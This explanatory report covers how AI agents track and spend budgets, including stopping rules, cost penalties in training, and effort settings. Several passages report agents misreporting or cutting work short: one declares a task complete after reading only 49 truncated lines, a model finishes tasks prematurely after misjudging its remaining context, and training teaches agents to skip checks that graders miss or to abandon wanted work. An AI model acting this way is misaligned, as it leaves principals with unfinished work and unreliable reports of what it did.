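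The agent with the tracker matched the accuracy of the agent with the higher limit at 31% lower cost. But at the same limit of 10 calls, the agent spent more with the tracker than without it, because agents tend to stop searching early unless they can see that they have calls left. The extra searching was good value in this case, at about 64 cents per additional correct answer, compared with about $2 when the researchers raised the limit instead. A principal who wanted the smallest bill would have spent least with the low limit and no tracker.

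These gains might not come from the budget information, because adding any text to a prompt can change how a model behaves. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, tested this with a placebo. Their agents repaired short programs under a strict token limit. One group received no message about the limit, a second was told what it was, and a third read an irrelevant sentence of similar length, which said that the task was part of a batch of automated evaluations.

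The agents that knew the limit solved 57.9% of the tasks, compared with 53.5% for those that received no message and 60.7% for those that received the irrelevant sentence. Agents that saw a countdown at every turn did no better than those that saw a neutral message equally often (58.0% compared with 58.7%). Liu and colleagues did not include a control with an irrelevant message, and their gains were smaller than the 7.2 points that Nabi and colleagues got from the irrelevant sentence.

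The placebo experiment doesn't settle whether a count helps large agents. It mainly tested a small open model, and its limit allowed only about two attempts per program, so there was almost nothing to plan. A count is more useful to an agent that has a hundred searches to allocate.

Models may also need training before they can use a budget meter. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, small models struggled to finish within budget even though they could see their remaining budget at every turn. After training that penalized overspending, they did much better, including with budgets they had not seen before and on a new benchmark. Keeping to a stated budget seems to transfer better than forecasting a cost, perhaps because an agent with a meter can adjust as it goes without predicting the total.

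Anthropic already offers a token countdown for most of its current models. According to its *Task budgets*, the developer sets a number of tokens and the model receives a running count of how many remain. The limit is advisory, so the model may exceed it to finish an action that would be disruptive to interrupt.

The countdown measures work rather than cost, because it counts each new token once, however often the model rereads it. In the earlier example of a 100-turn run, it would record 200,000 tokens, while the model would have read 10.1 million.

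A correct token count also can't help an agent that has misunderstood the task. In *Agent in a Bottle*, many runs used up all 5 million tokens even though the agents had a meter. Some of these runs improved substantially when the researchers removed the limit, which suggests that the agents had planned their token use badly. Another agent opened a file of millions of items, but the tool displayed only the first 49 lines and warned that it had cut the output short. The agent ignored the warning, answered 49 items and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

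## When a further step is worth its price

An agent with an exact record of what it has spent still has to decide whether to take the next step. Computer scientists worked on this problem in the 1980s for programs that had to reason in limited time. Their answer turns proportionality into a rule that can be calculated.

### The stopping rule

A further step is worth taking if, on average, it raises the value of the result by more than it costs. The net value of a step s is

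N(s) = E[V(after s)] − V(now) − c(s)

V(now) is the principal's expected gain if the agent stops and delivers its best result so far. E[V(after s)] is the same expectation once the agent has taken step s, and c(s) is the step's cost. The agent takes the step with the highest net value and stops when no step has a positive one. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013; first published in 1990) used this rule to control a program that plays Othello. The program won six of eight games against a standard search program while examining about a sixtieth as many positions.

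If a task is worth $100 and a further step costs $2, the step breaks even when it raises the chance of success by two percentage points. An increase of five points adds $5 of expected value, so the agent should take the step. An increase of one point adds only $1, so the agent should stop.

The formula leaves out money already spent. An agent that has spent $90 on the $100 task should still pay $15 for a step with a 50% chance of finishing it, because the step adds $50 of expected value. An agent that has spent only $2 should refuse to pay $15 for a 10% chance. A sensible agent can therefore spend more than the task was worth if it has bad luck.

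Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) prove in *Selecting Computations* that the best policy cannot spend more on average than perfect information would be worth. If the agent's current repair has a 60% chance of working, perfect information could add at most $40 to the expected value of a $100 task. At $2 a step, the agent should average no more than 20 further steps.

The rule also shows when an agent should give up on a failing tool. In the earlier example of a fault that may be temporary or permanent, a retry after four failures has a 1 in 34 chance of working, so it is worth $2.94 on a $100 task. After five failures, the chance is 1 in 66 and a retry is worth $1.52. If each retry costs $2, the agent should stop after the fifth failure, or after the twelfth if the task is worth $10,000. The accounting agent's calls cost a little over $3 each, so even if the record had been worth $1 billion,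 only 28 of the 15,000 calls would have been justified.

A step that only provides information has value only if the result could change what the agent does. If the bookshop's agent will replace the table of postage rates whatever the courier's website shows, it gains nothing by reading the website.

### Steps that pay off only together

Suppose the agent can find the bookshop's fault only by comparing the shop's postage table with the courier's price list. Reading each document costs $2. Reading both raises the chance of a successful repair by 40 percentage points, which is worth $40 on a $100 task, but reading only one adds nothing. An agent that judges each step as if it were the last calculates that reading either document would lose $2, so it reads neither and misses a net gain of $36.

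Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, call this one-step assumption "untenable in general", although it worked well in Othello. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule recommends continuing, the best policy continues too. So if the agent's numbers are right, the rule can err only by stopping too early.

They also prove that stopping is correct if the one-step rule implies stopping both now and at every later point. The retries meet this condition because each failure makes the next attempt less promising. Debugging and research often don't, since an agent may read ten files that it can understand only after reading the eleventh.

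The obvious remedy is to evaluate whole plans instead of single steps, but the number of plans grows quickly. Ten possible steps can form 30,240 different sequences of five. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013) explain in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* that this is why analysts usually assume only one more test, and they propose a statistical approximation for long series of tests. An agent could more simply evaluate a few sensible combinations of steps, such as reading both price lists, alongside the single steps.

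Deciding whether to take a step also costs money. At $20 per million output tokens, 1,000 tokens of reasoning about whether to run a web search cost two cents, twice the one-cent fee for the search. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), a reasoner that is already good is likely to do worse with perfect deliberation about how much to deliberate than with no such deliberation, though a moderate amount can beat both. An agent should therefore save explicit calculation for expensive steps and rely on good habits for cheap ones.

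In practice, the agent's estimates are also wrong. The overconfidence described in the previous section makes further steps look better than they are, which pushes agents to continue, while the one-step rule pushes them to stop. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

### Where the numbers come from

The principal rarely tells the agent what the result is worth. In the example, paying $2 for five extra points is right only if the task is worth more than $40. The agent doesn't need an exact value, but it does need to know whether the task is worth more than that. It also needs to know how much a dollar matters to this principal, because $40 is trivial to a bank but could be a day's profit for a small shop.

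An agent deciding whether to take a further step should also account for delay. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013; first presented in 1987) describes a program that monitors a patient in intensive care. The program estimates the probability that the patient has a certain condition, and its estimate becomes more precise the longer it computes, but the patient is struggling to breathe in the meantime. Horvitz therefore discounts the value of the estimate more heavily the longer the program takes. The discounted value rises to a peak and then falls, and the program should stop at the peak even though its estimate is still improving. If the patient gets worse, the discount becomes steeper, and a rougher method that produces useful answers sooner becomes the better choice.

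The program can't work out the discount from the patient's symptoms. Horvitz assumes that a physician has supplied it in advance. Most agents aren't given a discount in advance, so they have to ask for it, infer it or use a default.

Asking the principal what a repair is worth takes up their time, valued at $5 for the five-minute question in the earlier example. Suppose the repair is equally likely to be worth $20 or $500, and a $40 investigation is certain to find the fault. An agent that investigates without asking loses the principal $20 half the time, or $10 on average, so it should ask first. If the investigation cost $25, the average loss would be only $2.50, which is less than the $5 cost of asking, so the agent should investigate without asking.

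In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that makes this kind of calculation. A language model assigns probabilities to the user's possible intentions, simulates the answers to each question, and asks only if the expected improvement exceeds a fixed penalty per question. In one test, the agent played a guessing game in which a correct medical diagnosis was worth ten times as many points as a correctly guessed animal. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it outscored the best alternatives when the penalty was 0.01, 0.02 or 0.05 points per question. When the penalty was 0.20 points, it kept asking questions that weren't worth the penalty and scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked anything scored 0.

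The researchers also had to choose the penalty for asking a question themselves, and they call modeling the burden on a user an open problem. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) refines this measure by adding penalties for questions that are hard to read or that the agent could have avoided. For example, a shopping agent doesn't need to ask for a price shown on the product page, though asking what size the shopper wants can be useful.

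Sometimes an agent burdens the user less by acting and letting the user correct any mistake than by asking first. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares the expected benefit of asking a question with that of a later correction. Its agent had greater task success and asked fewer questions than the alternatives tested, on ambiguous questions and household planning. Acting first suits a draft email better than a bank transfer, because the user can correct the draft before it does any harm.

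Inferring the value takes less of the principal's time. The bookshop's records might show that it is refunding $500 a day, which would settle whether a $40 investigation is worthwhile. But the principal may never see a wrong guess, and so never correct it. Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diagnoses, where mistakes were more serious.

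A default, such as spending up to $10 without asking, requires no calculation. Horvitz points out that a default can be worth more than a computed answer under severe time pressure. The $10 limit will be too low for a bank and too high for some hobbyists, but these users can see and change it. An agent could follow the default for small sums, adjust it when it finds evidence such as the refunds, and ask when a large expense depends on the answer.

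### How current agents choose

If an agent knows every price and only has to find the cheapest route to a fixed result, the problem is mostly arithmetic. *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on such problems. The agents planned parts of a trip with tools that cost between 15 and 25 units each, and could also buy bundles of tools at slightly different prices. GPT-5, the best of the ten, found the cheapest sequence in 95.5% of five-step tasks and 74.8% of eight-step tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate fell from 83.7% to 35.2%. When prices changed during the task, GPT-5 succeeded only 34.9% of the time in the hardest setting.

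These figures overstate the waste. On eight-step tasks, GPT-5's route cost on average only about 0.3 units more than the cheapest one, a small fraction of the price of one tool. The models also chose better when prices differed more. The failures after a price change are more worrying, because prices may well change while an agent works for hours.

Agents usually have to choose under uncertainty too. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) starts with a puzzle in which one of three boxes holds a prize. The agent can guess at once or look inside a box first, but each look shrinks the prize by a known factor. If a look leaves 90% of the prize, the agent should guess only when it is more than 90% sure of a box, and otherwise look in the most likely one.

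Even a small open model can apply the stopping rule if it has the probabilities and can reason before answering. Qwen3-8B followed the best policy in 94% of puzzles when the prompt gave the probability for each box. Without the probabilities, which the policy requires, it did so in 23%. With the probabilities but no reasoning before its answer, it did so in 20%.

The model is much worse at estimating the odds itself. Ding and colleagues let it answer factual questions from memory or look up a document for a deduction from its reward. Looking something up every time raised accuracy from 22.6% to 57.8% but, after the deductions, slightly lowered the average reward from 0.226 to 0.213. The model therefore had to know which questions it could already answer. Its stated confidence was off by about 62 percentage points on average before the researchers corrected it using earlier results. Giving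 the model the corrected figures raised its reward only from 0.283 to 0.293, a much smaller gain than it got from knowing the odds in the puzzle.

In a third task, the agent had to load a data file whose format it could partly guess from the file's name. It could test its guesses first or run its code and see whether it worked, and each action carried a penalty. Training that rewarded correct answers and subtracted these penalties raised accuracy to 99.7%, but the agent then always tested first, no matter how large the penalty for testing was relative to the penalty for running the code. When the researchers gave it estimated probabilities for each format, its choices varied with the penalties.

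*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company Atlassian published in August, combines these decisions in 304 tasks with a stated budget and a price for every action. A local search costs 18 units, reading a document 22, a web search 70, a deep-research tool 260 and calling a person 520. Some tasks require deep research, while a cheap search is enough for others. In the rest, the agent must choose between a cheap and an expensive model or recognize that the question has no answer.

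The study covers seven agents, but four worked through a different interface that did not record their use of these prices. The conclusions about cost therefore rest on the other three: GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model. Between 3.9% and 24.0% of their attempts were correct, drew on evidence and stayed within budget. Each of the three scored 7.3% or lower on at least one of two groups of tasks, one that mostly rewards thrift and one that includes the tasks requiring extra spending.

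Wu and colleagues then changed the budget. Solving the 115 deep-research tasks costs about 322 units. With a budget of 202 units, GPT-5.4 never bought deep research, which was right because it couldn't afford to. With 370 units it did so once, and with 644 units three times. On 72 tasks that a cheap search could solve, all three agents spent more as the budget rose:

| Agent | Average spent, budget of 90 | Budget of 240 | Budget of 480 |
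|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34 | 62 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet | 122 | 161 | 191 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 | 191 | 248 |

Under the stopping rule, a budget limits what the agent can spend but doesn't change what a step is worth. GPT-5.4 failed to use a larger budget when it needed one, while Gemini bought unnecessary deep research in 19.4% of the cheap tasks at the highest budget, up from 1.4% at the lowest. A principal who raises an agent's budget to be safe may therefore only end up paying more.

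These results come from one attempt per task at each budget. GPT-5.4 made no tool calls in 64% to 79% of its attempts at the deep-research tasks, so it may have stopped for reasons unrelated to price.

In a newer test of when agents stop searching, *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant text. In the runs where the tool never recovered, the models called 97% to 100% of its results useless when asked, yet most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents chose to answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose to answer on one question out of 284, although it got 114 of them right when the software made it answer at that point.

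Telling the models the penalty for searching helped only partly. The prompt specified a penalty of 0.05 points per search and a reward of 1 point for a correct answer, so a search was worth making only if it raised the chance of success by more than five percentage points. The three smallest models still waited until their last permitted action to answer. Haiku, by contrast, answered almost every question regardless of the evidence, which happened to score well. Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest model in the study, took some account of the evidence without any prompting, but it still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where a rule of stopping after five useless results would have ended the search.

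Models may have more information about whether a step is needed than they use. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), researchers could tell from a model's internal activity, before it had written anything, whether it needed a tool. Steering the model with this signal cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%, whereas the best alternative with similar accuracy cut calls by 4.2%.

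### How much thrift the rule supports

How careful an agent should be with money depends mainly on what a mistake would cost. If a check costs $2 and a mistake would cost L dollars, the check is worth making when its chance of preventing the mistake is greater than 2/L.

| Mistake | Cost of the mistake | Chance of preventing it that justifies a $2 check |
|---|---|---|
| A typing error on a product page | $20 | 10% |
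| A wrong postage table | $500 | 0.4% |
| A damaged payment database | $50,000 | 0.004% |

For the typing error, an agent should be selective about its checks, but for the payment database it should make almost any check that could plausibly find a fault. Skipping one to save $2 would serve its principal badly. High stakes still don't justify every check, because opening an unchanged file for the sixth time is unlikely to prevent anything, however important the file is.

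At current prices, the rule gives the bookshop's agent little reason to economize on tokens. A shop that refunds $500 a day loses about $21 for each hour the fault continues, while the earlier 100-turn run costs about $5 with caching. If the agent saved the full $5 but took an hour longer to finish, the shop would be about $16 worse off.

The balance changes when each result is worth very little. If a company uses an agent to sort a million customer messages a day and sorting each one correctly is worth one cent, a one-cent web search per message would cost as much as the work is worth. The balance also changes when the agent can buy things, as with the oversized servers for the DN42 index, whose extra capacity didn't make the index more useful.

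## How cost is built into training

The stopping rule compares what a step is worth with what it costs, and developers can build the same comparison into an agent's training. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, or reward. If the program rewards only success, a repair that takes 100 turns gets the same reward as one that takes ten, so training doesn't favor the shorter one.

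### Subtracting the cost

The simplest remedy is a cost penalty, which lowers the reward in proportion to what the agent spent:

reward = success − w × cost

Success is 1 or 0, and the weight w sets how much reward the agent loses for each unit of cost.

Suppose the bookshop's agent can look for the postage fault in two ways. A short method succeeds 60% of the time and costs one unit, while a long method succeeds 80% of the time and costs four. The agent can also give up at once, which costs nothing and scores zero. Its average score is 0.6 − w with the short method and 0.8 − 4w with the long one.

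| Weight | Short method | Long method | Giving up | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0 | Long method |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | Short method |
| 0.7 | −0.10 | −2.00 | 0 | Giving up |

The long method adds 0.2 to the chance of success for three more units of cost, so it is the best choice when the weight on cost is below 0.2/3, or about 0.067. The short method is best from there up to 0.6, and above 0.6 the agent does best by giving up.

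Any of these results can be right, because the weight is the price of a unit as a share of what the task is worth. If a unit costs $2 and the repair is worth $100, the correct weight is 0.02, and the penalty trains the agent to follow the stopping rule. A weight of 0.7 would be correct for a repair worth less than $3, and the shop would be better off not doing that repair. But if the developer sets the weight too high, the agent learns to abandon work that its principal wants done. Giving up is also easy to learn, as Lin and colleagues found when their small forecasting model ended up answering "impossible" every time.

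### Letting the weight adjust itself

A developer may find it easier to name an acceptable average cost than a weight. In that case, training can search for the weight. After each batch of runs, the program compares the average cost with the target and updates the weight:

new w = max(0, w + η × (average cost − target))

The number η controls how fast the weight moves. With a target of 2.5 units and a starting weight of zero, the agent first learns the long method, which uses four units, so the weight rises. Once the weight passes 0.067, the agent switches to the short method, the average drops to one unit, and the weight falls again. The weight ends up hovering around 0.067. An agent that uses each method half the time meets the target and succeeds in 70% of its runs.

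If the target is unrealistically low, the agent again has an incentive to give up. To average half a unit, it would have to abandon half its tasks, and the weight would rise to 0.6 to make it do so. An average can also hide a disastrous run, since 99 runs at one unit and one at 151 units average 2.5 units.

### Charging only for success

Some developers subtract the penalty only when the agent succeeds. With a penalty weight of w, the average reward is then 0.6 × (1 − w) for the short method and 0.8 × (1 − 4w) for the long one. The long method has the higher average reward when w is below about 0.077, and the short method is better than giving up until w reaches 1. At a weight of 0.7, where the agent learns to give up under the plain penalty, the short method still has an average reward of 0.18.

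In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) used a reward that favors short correct answers to reduce how long models reason about mathematics problems. A wrong answer receives 0, and a correct one receives 1 − α·f, where f lies between 0 and 1 and increases with the answer's length relative to the model's other correct answers to the same problem. Because α is less than 1, any correct answer receives more than a wrong one. Lengths are compared within each problem so that the model isn't penalized for reasoning longer on hard problems.

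After 100 training steps, a model with 7 billion parameters and α set to 0.1 used about 2,800 tokens per problem on the MATH benchmark instead of 4,000, and its accuracy fell by 1%. With α at 0.2, it used about 9,000 tokens instead of 14,000 on problems from a harder competition, and its accuracy fell by 2%. Compared with the same training without a penalty, an α of 0.2 saved 77% of tokens on grade-school problems and 22% on the competition, so the savings were largest on the easiest problems. With α at 0.4, the answers shortened quickly and accuracy fell further. All the tests were in mathematics, so they don't show whether the model would also use fewer tokens on other work.

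The weight doesn't always control how hard training pushes. Many training programs compare each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem and divide the difference by their spread. If every attempt is correct, the rewards differ only because of length, and if they are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the shortest answer gets an advantage of

(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3

for any α. A tiny penalty then pushes as hard as a large one. When Arora and Zanette tried this scaling, length and accuracy both fell sharply, so they left it out.

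Penalizing calls only in successful runs has a more serious drawback for agents, because failed runs incur no penalty. The accounting agent that made 15,000 calls without fixing its record would have earned zero, the same as if it had stopped after the first. Each extra retry also had a tiny chance of earning a positive reward, so this design would favor retrying forever. A penalty of 0.001 per call, applied whether or not the run succeeded, would have given that run a score of −15. A developer who wants to prevent runaway loops therefore has to penalize calls in failed runs too.

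### Fewer tool calls

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *OTC*, applied a success-only penalty to tool calls. They assumed that each question has a minimum number of calls that a given model needs to answer it correctly, and they reduced the reward for correct answers that used more. In tests with web search and code execution, their small models reduced calls by up to 73.1% with comparable accuracy.

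They also report that "tool productivity" rose by up to 229.4%. *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, a later version of the work, defines this as correct answers divided by tool calls. This measure is a poor guide for a principal because it ignores how much a correct answer is worth. If each unit in the bookshop example is one call, the short method yields 0.6 correct answers per call and the long method 0.2, so the short method scores three times as high even if the repair is worth a million dollars.

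Later comparisons found larger losses. *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports a 14.2% drop in correct answers for OTC in one case, although it allowed every agent only one tool call. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) is gentler and penalizes only calls beyond an allowance based on a known solution. An agent with an allowance of ten calls can use all ten without penalty, and the penalty then grows with each extra call.

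*CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test on longer tasks. The paper first examines 221 runs by two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and code. A judge model classified 68% of all calls as removable, and 83% of the runs contained at least one such call. The larger model wasted calls about as often as the smaller one.

Their reward compares the agent's calls with a reference budget for each task, which a judge model estimates before training by cutting a successful run down to its essential steps. If u is the number of calls divided by this budget, a successful run that finds all the necessary evidence earns, at the standard setting,

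1 + 0.5 × tanh(1 − u)

A run that uses exactly its budget earns 1, a run at half the budget earns 1.23, and a run at double the budget earns 0.62. Repeated calls count twice, and missing evidence adds to the cost, so the agent can't earn the full bonus by skipping its research. Failed runs earn partial credit for the evidence they found. This credit is always less than a success earns, and it also shrinks as the cost grows.

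The formula keeps the reward for success above 0.5, so it barely penalizes further use once a run is far over budget. Going from five times the budget to six lowers the reward by less than 0.001. In these experiments, a limit of 20 calls per run capped use beyond that point.

Ye and colleagues also put a "low" or "high" effort tag in most training prompts and penalized each call more heavily under "low". The table shows the share of GAIA questions answered correctly and the average number of calls.

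| Model size | Before this training | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 27.5%, 8.3 calls | 31.9%, 5.0 calls | 31.9%, 7.6 calls |
| 9 billion | 40.2%, 8.3 calls | 39.8%, 3.4 calls | 43.8%, 4.4 calls |
| 27 billion | 51.3%, 10.7 calls | 57.4%, 5.2 calls | 54.7%, 6.1 calls |

In most cases the agents became both cheaper and more accurate. This was possible because much of the earlier spending had gone into runs with little chance of success. At low effort, 58.5% of the 9-billion model's savings came from runs that had previously hit the 20-call limit, nearly all of which had ended in a wrong answer. The share of runs that hit the limit fell from 15.6% to 1.4%. But the judge model classed about a fifth of the removed calls as necessary.

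On new tasks, the agents still made fewer calls, but they were less reliable at choosing which calls to drop. Ye and colleagues tested them on four sets of simpler questions, most of which need only two lookups. At low effort, the 27-billion-parameter model made about a third as many calls as before and the 4-billion model about half as many, with no significant loss of accuracy. The 9-billion model made 23% as many calls and became less accurate on all four sets, falling from 75.8% to 63.2% on one of them.

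For comparison, they also trained models with OTC's method. On GAIA, these models matched the original models' accuracy with 39% to 50% fewer tool calls, which supports OTC's finding. On the simpler questions, the method cut too many calls, and the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one set fell from 45.2% to 30.6%. Training eventually collapsed for the 27-billion-parameter model, which averaged 0.01 calls per run after step 300, so the published results come from an earlier point in training.

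OTC's way of setting the standard may have contributed. It compares each attempt with the correct attempt that used the fewest tool calls on the same question, so one lucky guess without a search makes every search count as waste. Once none of the attempts make calls, the penalty is the same for all of them, and training has little to push the agent back toward searching. Ye and colleagues avoid this by using a fixed standard and including a known successful run in every comparison.

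These experiments count calls, but a call can cost a cent or thousands of dollars. The agent that ordered oversized servers for DN42 needed only a handful of calls, so a penalty on calls would hardly have reflected the bill. To train an agent to spend an external budget with restraint, a developer would have to include the price of each purchase in the cost.

### Budgets in the prompt

Even with accurate prices, one fixed weight can't suit every principal. Suppose a unit costs $2, the two methods succeed as often as before, and a repair is worth $20 to a hobbyist and $500 to the bookshop.

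| Principal | Correct weight | Average gain, short method | Average gain, long method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0.1 | $10 | $8 |
| Bookshop | 0.004 | $298 | $392 |

An agent trained with the hobbyist's weight uses the short method for everyone and costs the bookshop $94 per repair. An agent trained with the bookshop's weight costs the hobbyist $2. The bookshop's lower weight does less harm here, but it is still wrong for the hobbyist, and the developer has to choose a weight before meeting either of them. Designers of low-impact agents face the same difficulty when they set the weight of an impact penalty.

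Developers can instead vary the budget during training and state it in the prompt, so that the model learns to respond to it. If the program rewards only successes within budget, the agent in the example should learn to use the short method with a budget of one unit and the long method with a budget of four. The principal then makes the choice that the developer would otherwise have made.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters this way on mathematics problems. Each prompt ended with an instruction to think for a certain number of tokens, between 100 and 4,000. The reward was

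correct − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|

so the model lost 0.3 points for missing the requested length by 1,000 tokens in either direction. It was about 1% less accurate than a comparable model trained without the length term. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, it was 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than an approach that controls length from outside, by cutting the reasoning off or inserting "Wait" to prolong it. A trained model can plan a short solution, while the cutoff often interrupts a long one.

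This reward teaches the model to match the requested length but not to save tokens, since it loses points for finishing early. A second version treats the requested length as a maximum and gives shorter correct answers more credit. The model trained on it was as accurate as the one trained without a length term, and often used as little as half the tokens of the model trained on the first version.

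Accuracy also rose with the token budget in subjects other than mathematics, but output length matched the requested length less closely. The first version's average output was within about 3% of the requested length in mathematics and off by 20% to 40% on law-school entrance questions, science and general knowledge.

An agent's budget has to last through many turns, and stating it without training may not help. When Ye and colleagues told their untrained 9-billion-parameter model its call budget, it made slightly more calls than before and its success rate fell from 40.2% to 35.4%. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, a study by researchers at Apple and Oxford, compared eleven ways of training agents by how often the agents completed the task within their budget.

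Agents trained on success alone spent roughly the same amount whatever their budget was, even though they could see it. Results for six of the other rewards differed widely. The last column gives each reward's average shortfall, in percentage points, from the best method at each budget.

| Treatment of overspending | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Self-adjusting penalty plus a charge for the size of the overrun | 2.9 |
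| Zero reward | 3.3 |
| Charge for all spending from the first action | 3.8 |
| Reward of −1 | 6.0 |
| Self-adjusting penalty alone | 7.5 |
| Software stops the run at the limit | 7.6 |

Letting a run continue past its budget and then giving it zero reward worked better than stopping it at the limit, probably because the model could also learn from what it did after the limit. The top three methods performed similarly, so a developer would lose little by choosing the simple zero reward.

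A reward of −1 for overrunning made the agents keep to their budgets most reliably, but it also made them succeed less often. If a plan has a probability p of succeeding within budget and otherwise overruns, its average reward is p − (1 − p). This is negative when p is below one half, so an agent does better to stop than to try a plan with a 40% chance of success. If overrunning earns zero instead, the same plan is worth trying.

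The self-adjusting penalty has a separate weight for each budget, which rises when runs exceed that budget too often. If all budgets shared one weight, an agent could exceed the small ones and compensate by staying within the large ones. Used alone, though, this penalty is the same whether a run exceeds its budget by one step or by fifty.

The trained agents also learned to economize on what the researchers counted, which was steps. With a budget of ten steps, the 9-billion-parameter model made about 1.9 app calls per step, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 with a budget of 32. This is sensible if steps are scarce, but it would save no money for a principal who pays by the call.

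The improvement carried over to a new benchmark of personal-assistant tasks. The agents acted by writing Python code there, as they had in training, and each had learned to manage only one kind of budget.

The principal also has to choose the size of a stated budget. In the bookshop example, the agent is no more successful with a budget of three units than with a budget of one. With a budget of 400, an agent that loses reward only for overspending has no reason to save anything.

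### What laboratories disclose

Several laboratories now describe cost penalties in their reports. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a group of open models, lists a penalty on tool calls that applies to all runs in knowledge work, but only to correct runs in tool use and search. In those two areas, therefore, a failed run avoids the penalty however many calls it makes. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a cruder measure, which cuts the reward for a correct answer when the text contains words such as "wait" and "hmm". Sampled mathematics answers contained an average of 0.6 such words, compared with 7.3 in a run without this training.

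Most of the other disclosures concern effort settings, which let customers choose how much work the model does. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes giving the model an effort value during training to set the budget for each run. The reward includes a linear penalty for length, and a run that exhausts its budget ends with no credit for correctness. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports reinforcement learning at several effort levels. According to the Apple and Oxford researchers, Moonshot trained a separate expert model for each level and then taught a single model to imitate them all. *ORBIT* (2026) uses a similar two-stage method for reasoning budgets.

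DeepSeek moved from separate modes to a scale of effort. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), published in June, describes a model with a mode without reasoning and two levels of effort. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from September, describes a model that was trained at a limited number of effort levels but can also work at values in between. Customers choose among low, high and max, which correspond to 50, 75 and 100 on the scale. Accuracy on reasoning and software tasks rises with effort, but most of the gain comes in the lower half of the range.

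A budget, like the token countdown that Anthropic offers, fixes an amount to spend. A "low effort" setting works more by discouraging each additional step, so the agent still spends more on a hard task than on an easy one. This suits a principal who knows roughly how much the result matters but not how much work it will take, though it doesn't protect them from an unusually large bill.

More effort improves results in some studies but not in others. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a set of simulated scientific investigations, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 57 of 84 problems at maximum effort with a limit of 393,216 tokens per call. It solved 32 at its default effort with a limit of 16,384. The higher token limit may account for part of the difference. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) found that effort mainly changed the agents' resource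 use. Claude Code's median new-token use rose from 29,400 at the lowest setting to 91,600 at the highest, while the study's measure of utility tended to fall.

Kimi's *use reasoning effort* lists "max" as the default reasoning effort for Kimi K3, so principals who never change the setting may pay for the most expensive one. Moonshot also used "max" for every result in the *Kimi K3* model card. Those scores are therefore not a reliable guide to the work customers get if they lower the effort to save money.

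## What goes wrong when agents are pressed to be cheap

A cost penalty counts every token, but the program that grades the work usually measures only part of its quality. Suppose the bookshop's agent can run a $2 check that prevents a $100 mistake in 4% of repairs. The check saves $4 on average, so the agent should run it. But if the grader used in training detects only a quarter of those mistakes, the check appears to save only $1, and the agent learns to skip it even though the developer priced it correctly.

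### Stopping early

An agent that underestimates how much room it has left may cut its work short. In September 2025, Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the model tracked its own context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. *The model that learned to worry* (fischerafael) reports that the model took shortcuts and finished tasks prematurely when it estimated that the window was nearly full. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were oddly precise. *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (Kellogg, 2025) adds that the model also summarized its work aggressively near the end of the window. Cognition responded by switching on a beta version with a window of a million tokens.

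Neither company appears to have published a test of whether later Claude models do the same. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that Cognition now lets Claude Fable 5 work through the night, which would be difficult if the agent kept finishing early. But this is a customer story on the seller's own website. In the search experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 had the opposite fault and often kept searching long after it should have stopped.

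Giving an agent a correct count of its remaining tokens, as Anthropic's countdown does, would stop it from miscounting but might not stop it from rushing when the count runs low. Developers could also reward an agent for leaving unfinished work so that someone else can take it over, which would give the agent an honest way to stop.

### Thinking too little

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models for both too much reasoning and too little. The benchmark has 1,460 easy questions, such as how long a one-meter steel rod is in centimeters, and 610 hard ones, including mazes, logic puzzles and competition mathematics. A model scores well if it answers the easy questions with little reasoning and still gets the hard ones right. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 71.1%.

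Qwen3-8B, a small open model that can work with its reasoning on or off, shows how much depends on the question:

| Questions | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95.9% correct, no reasoning tokens | 98.1% correct, 1,588 tokens |
| Hard | 14.0% correct, 2,223 tokens | 47.7% correct, 13,858 tokens |

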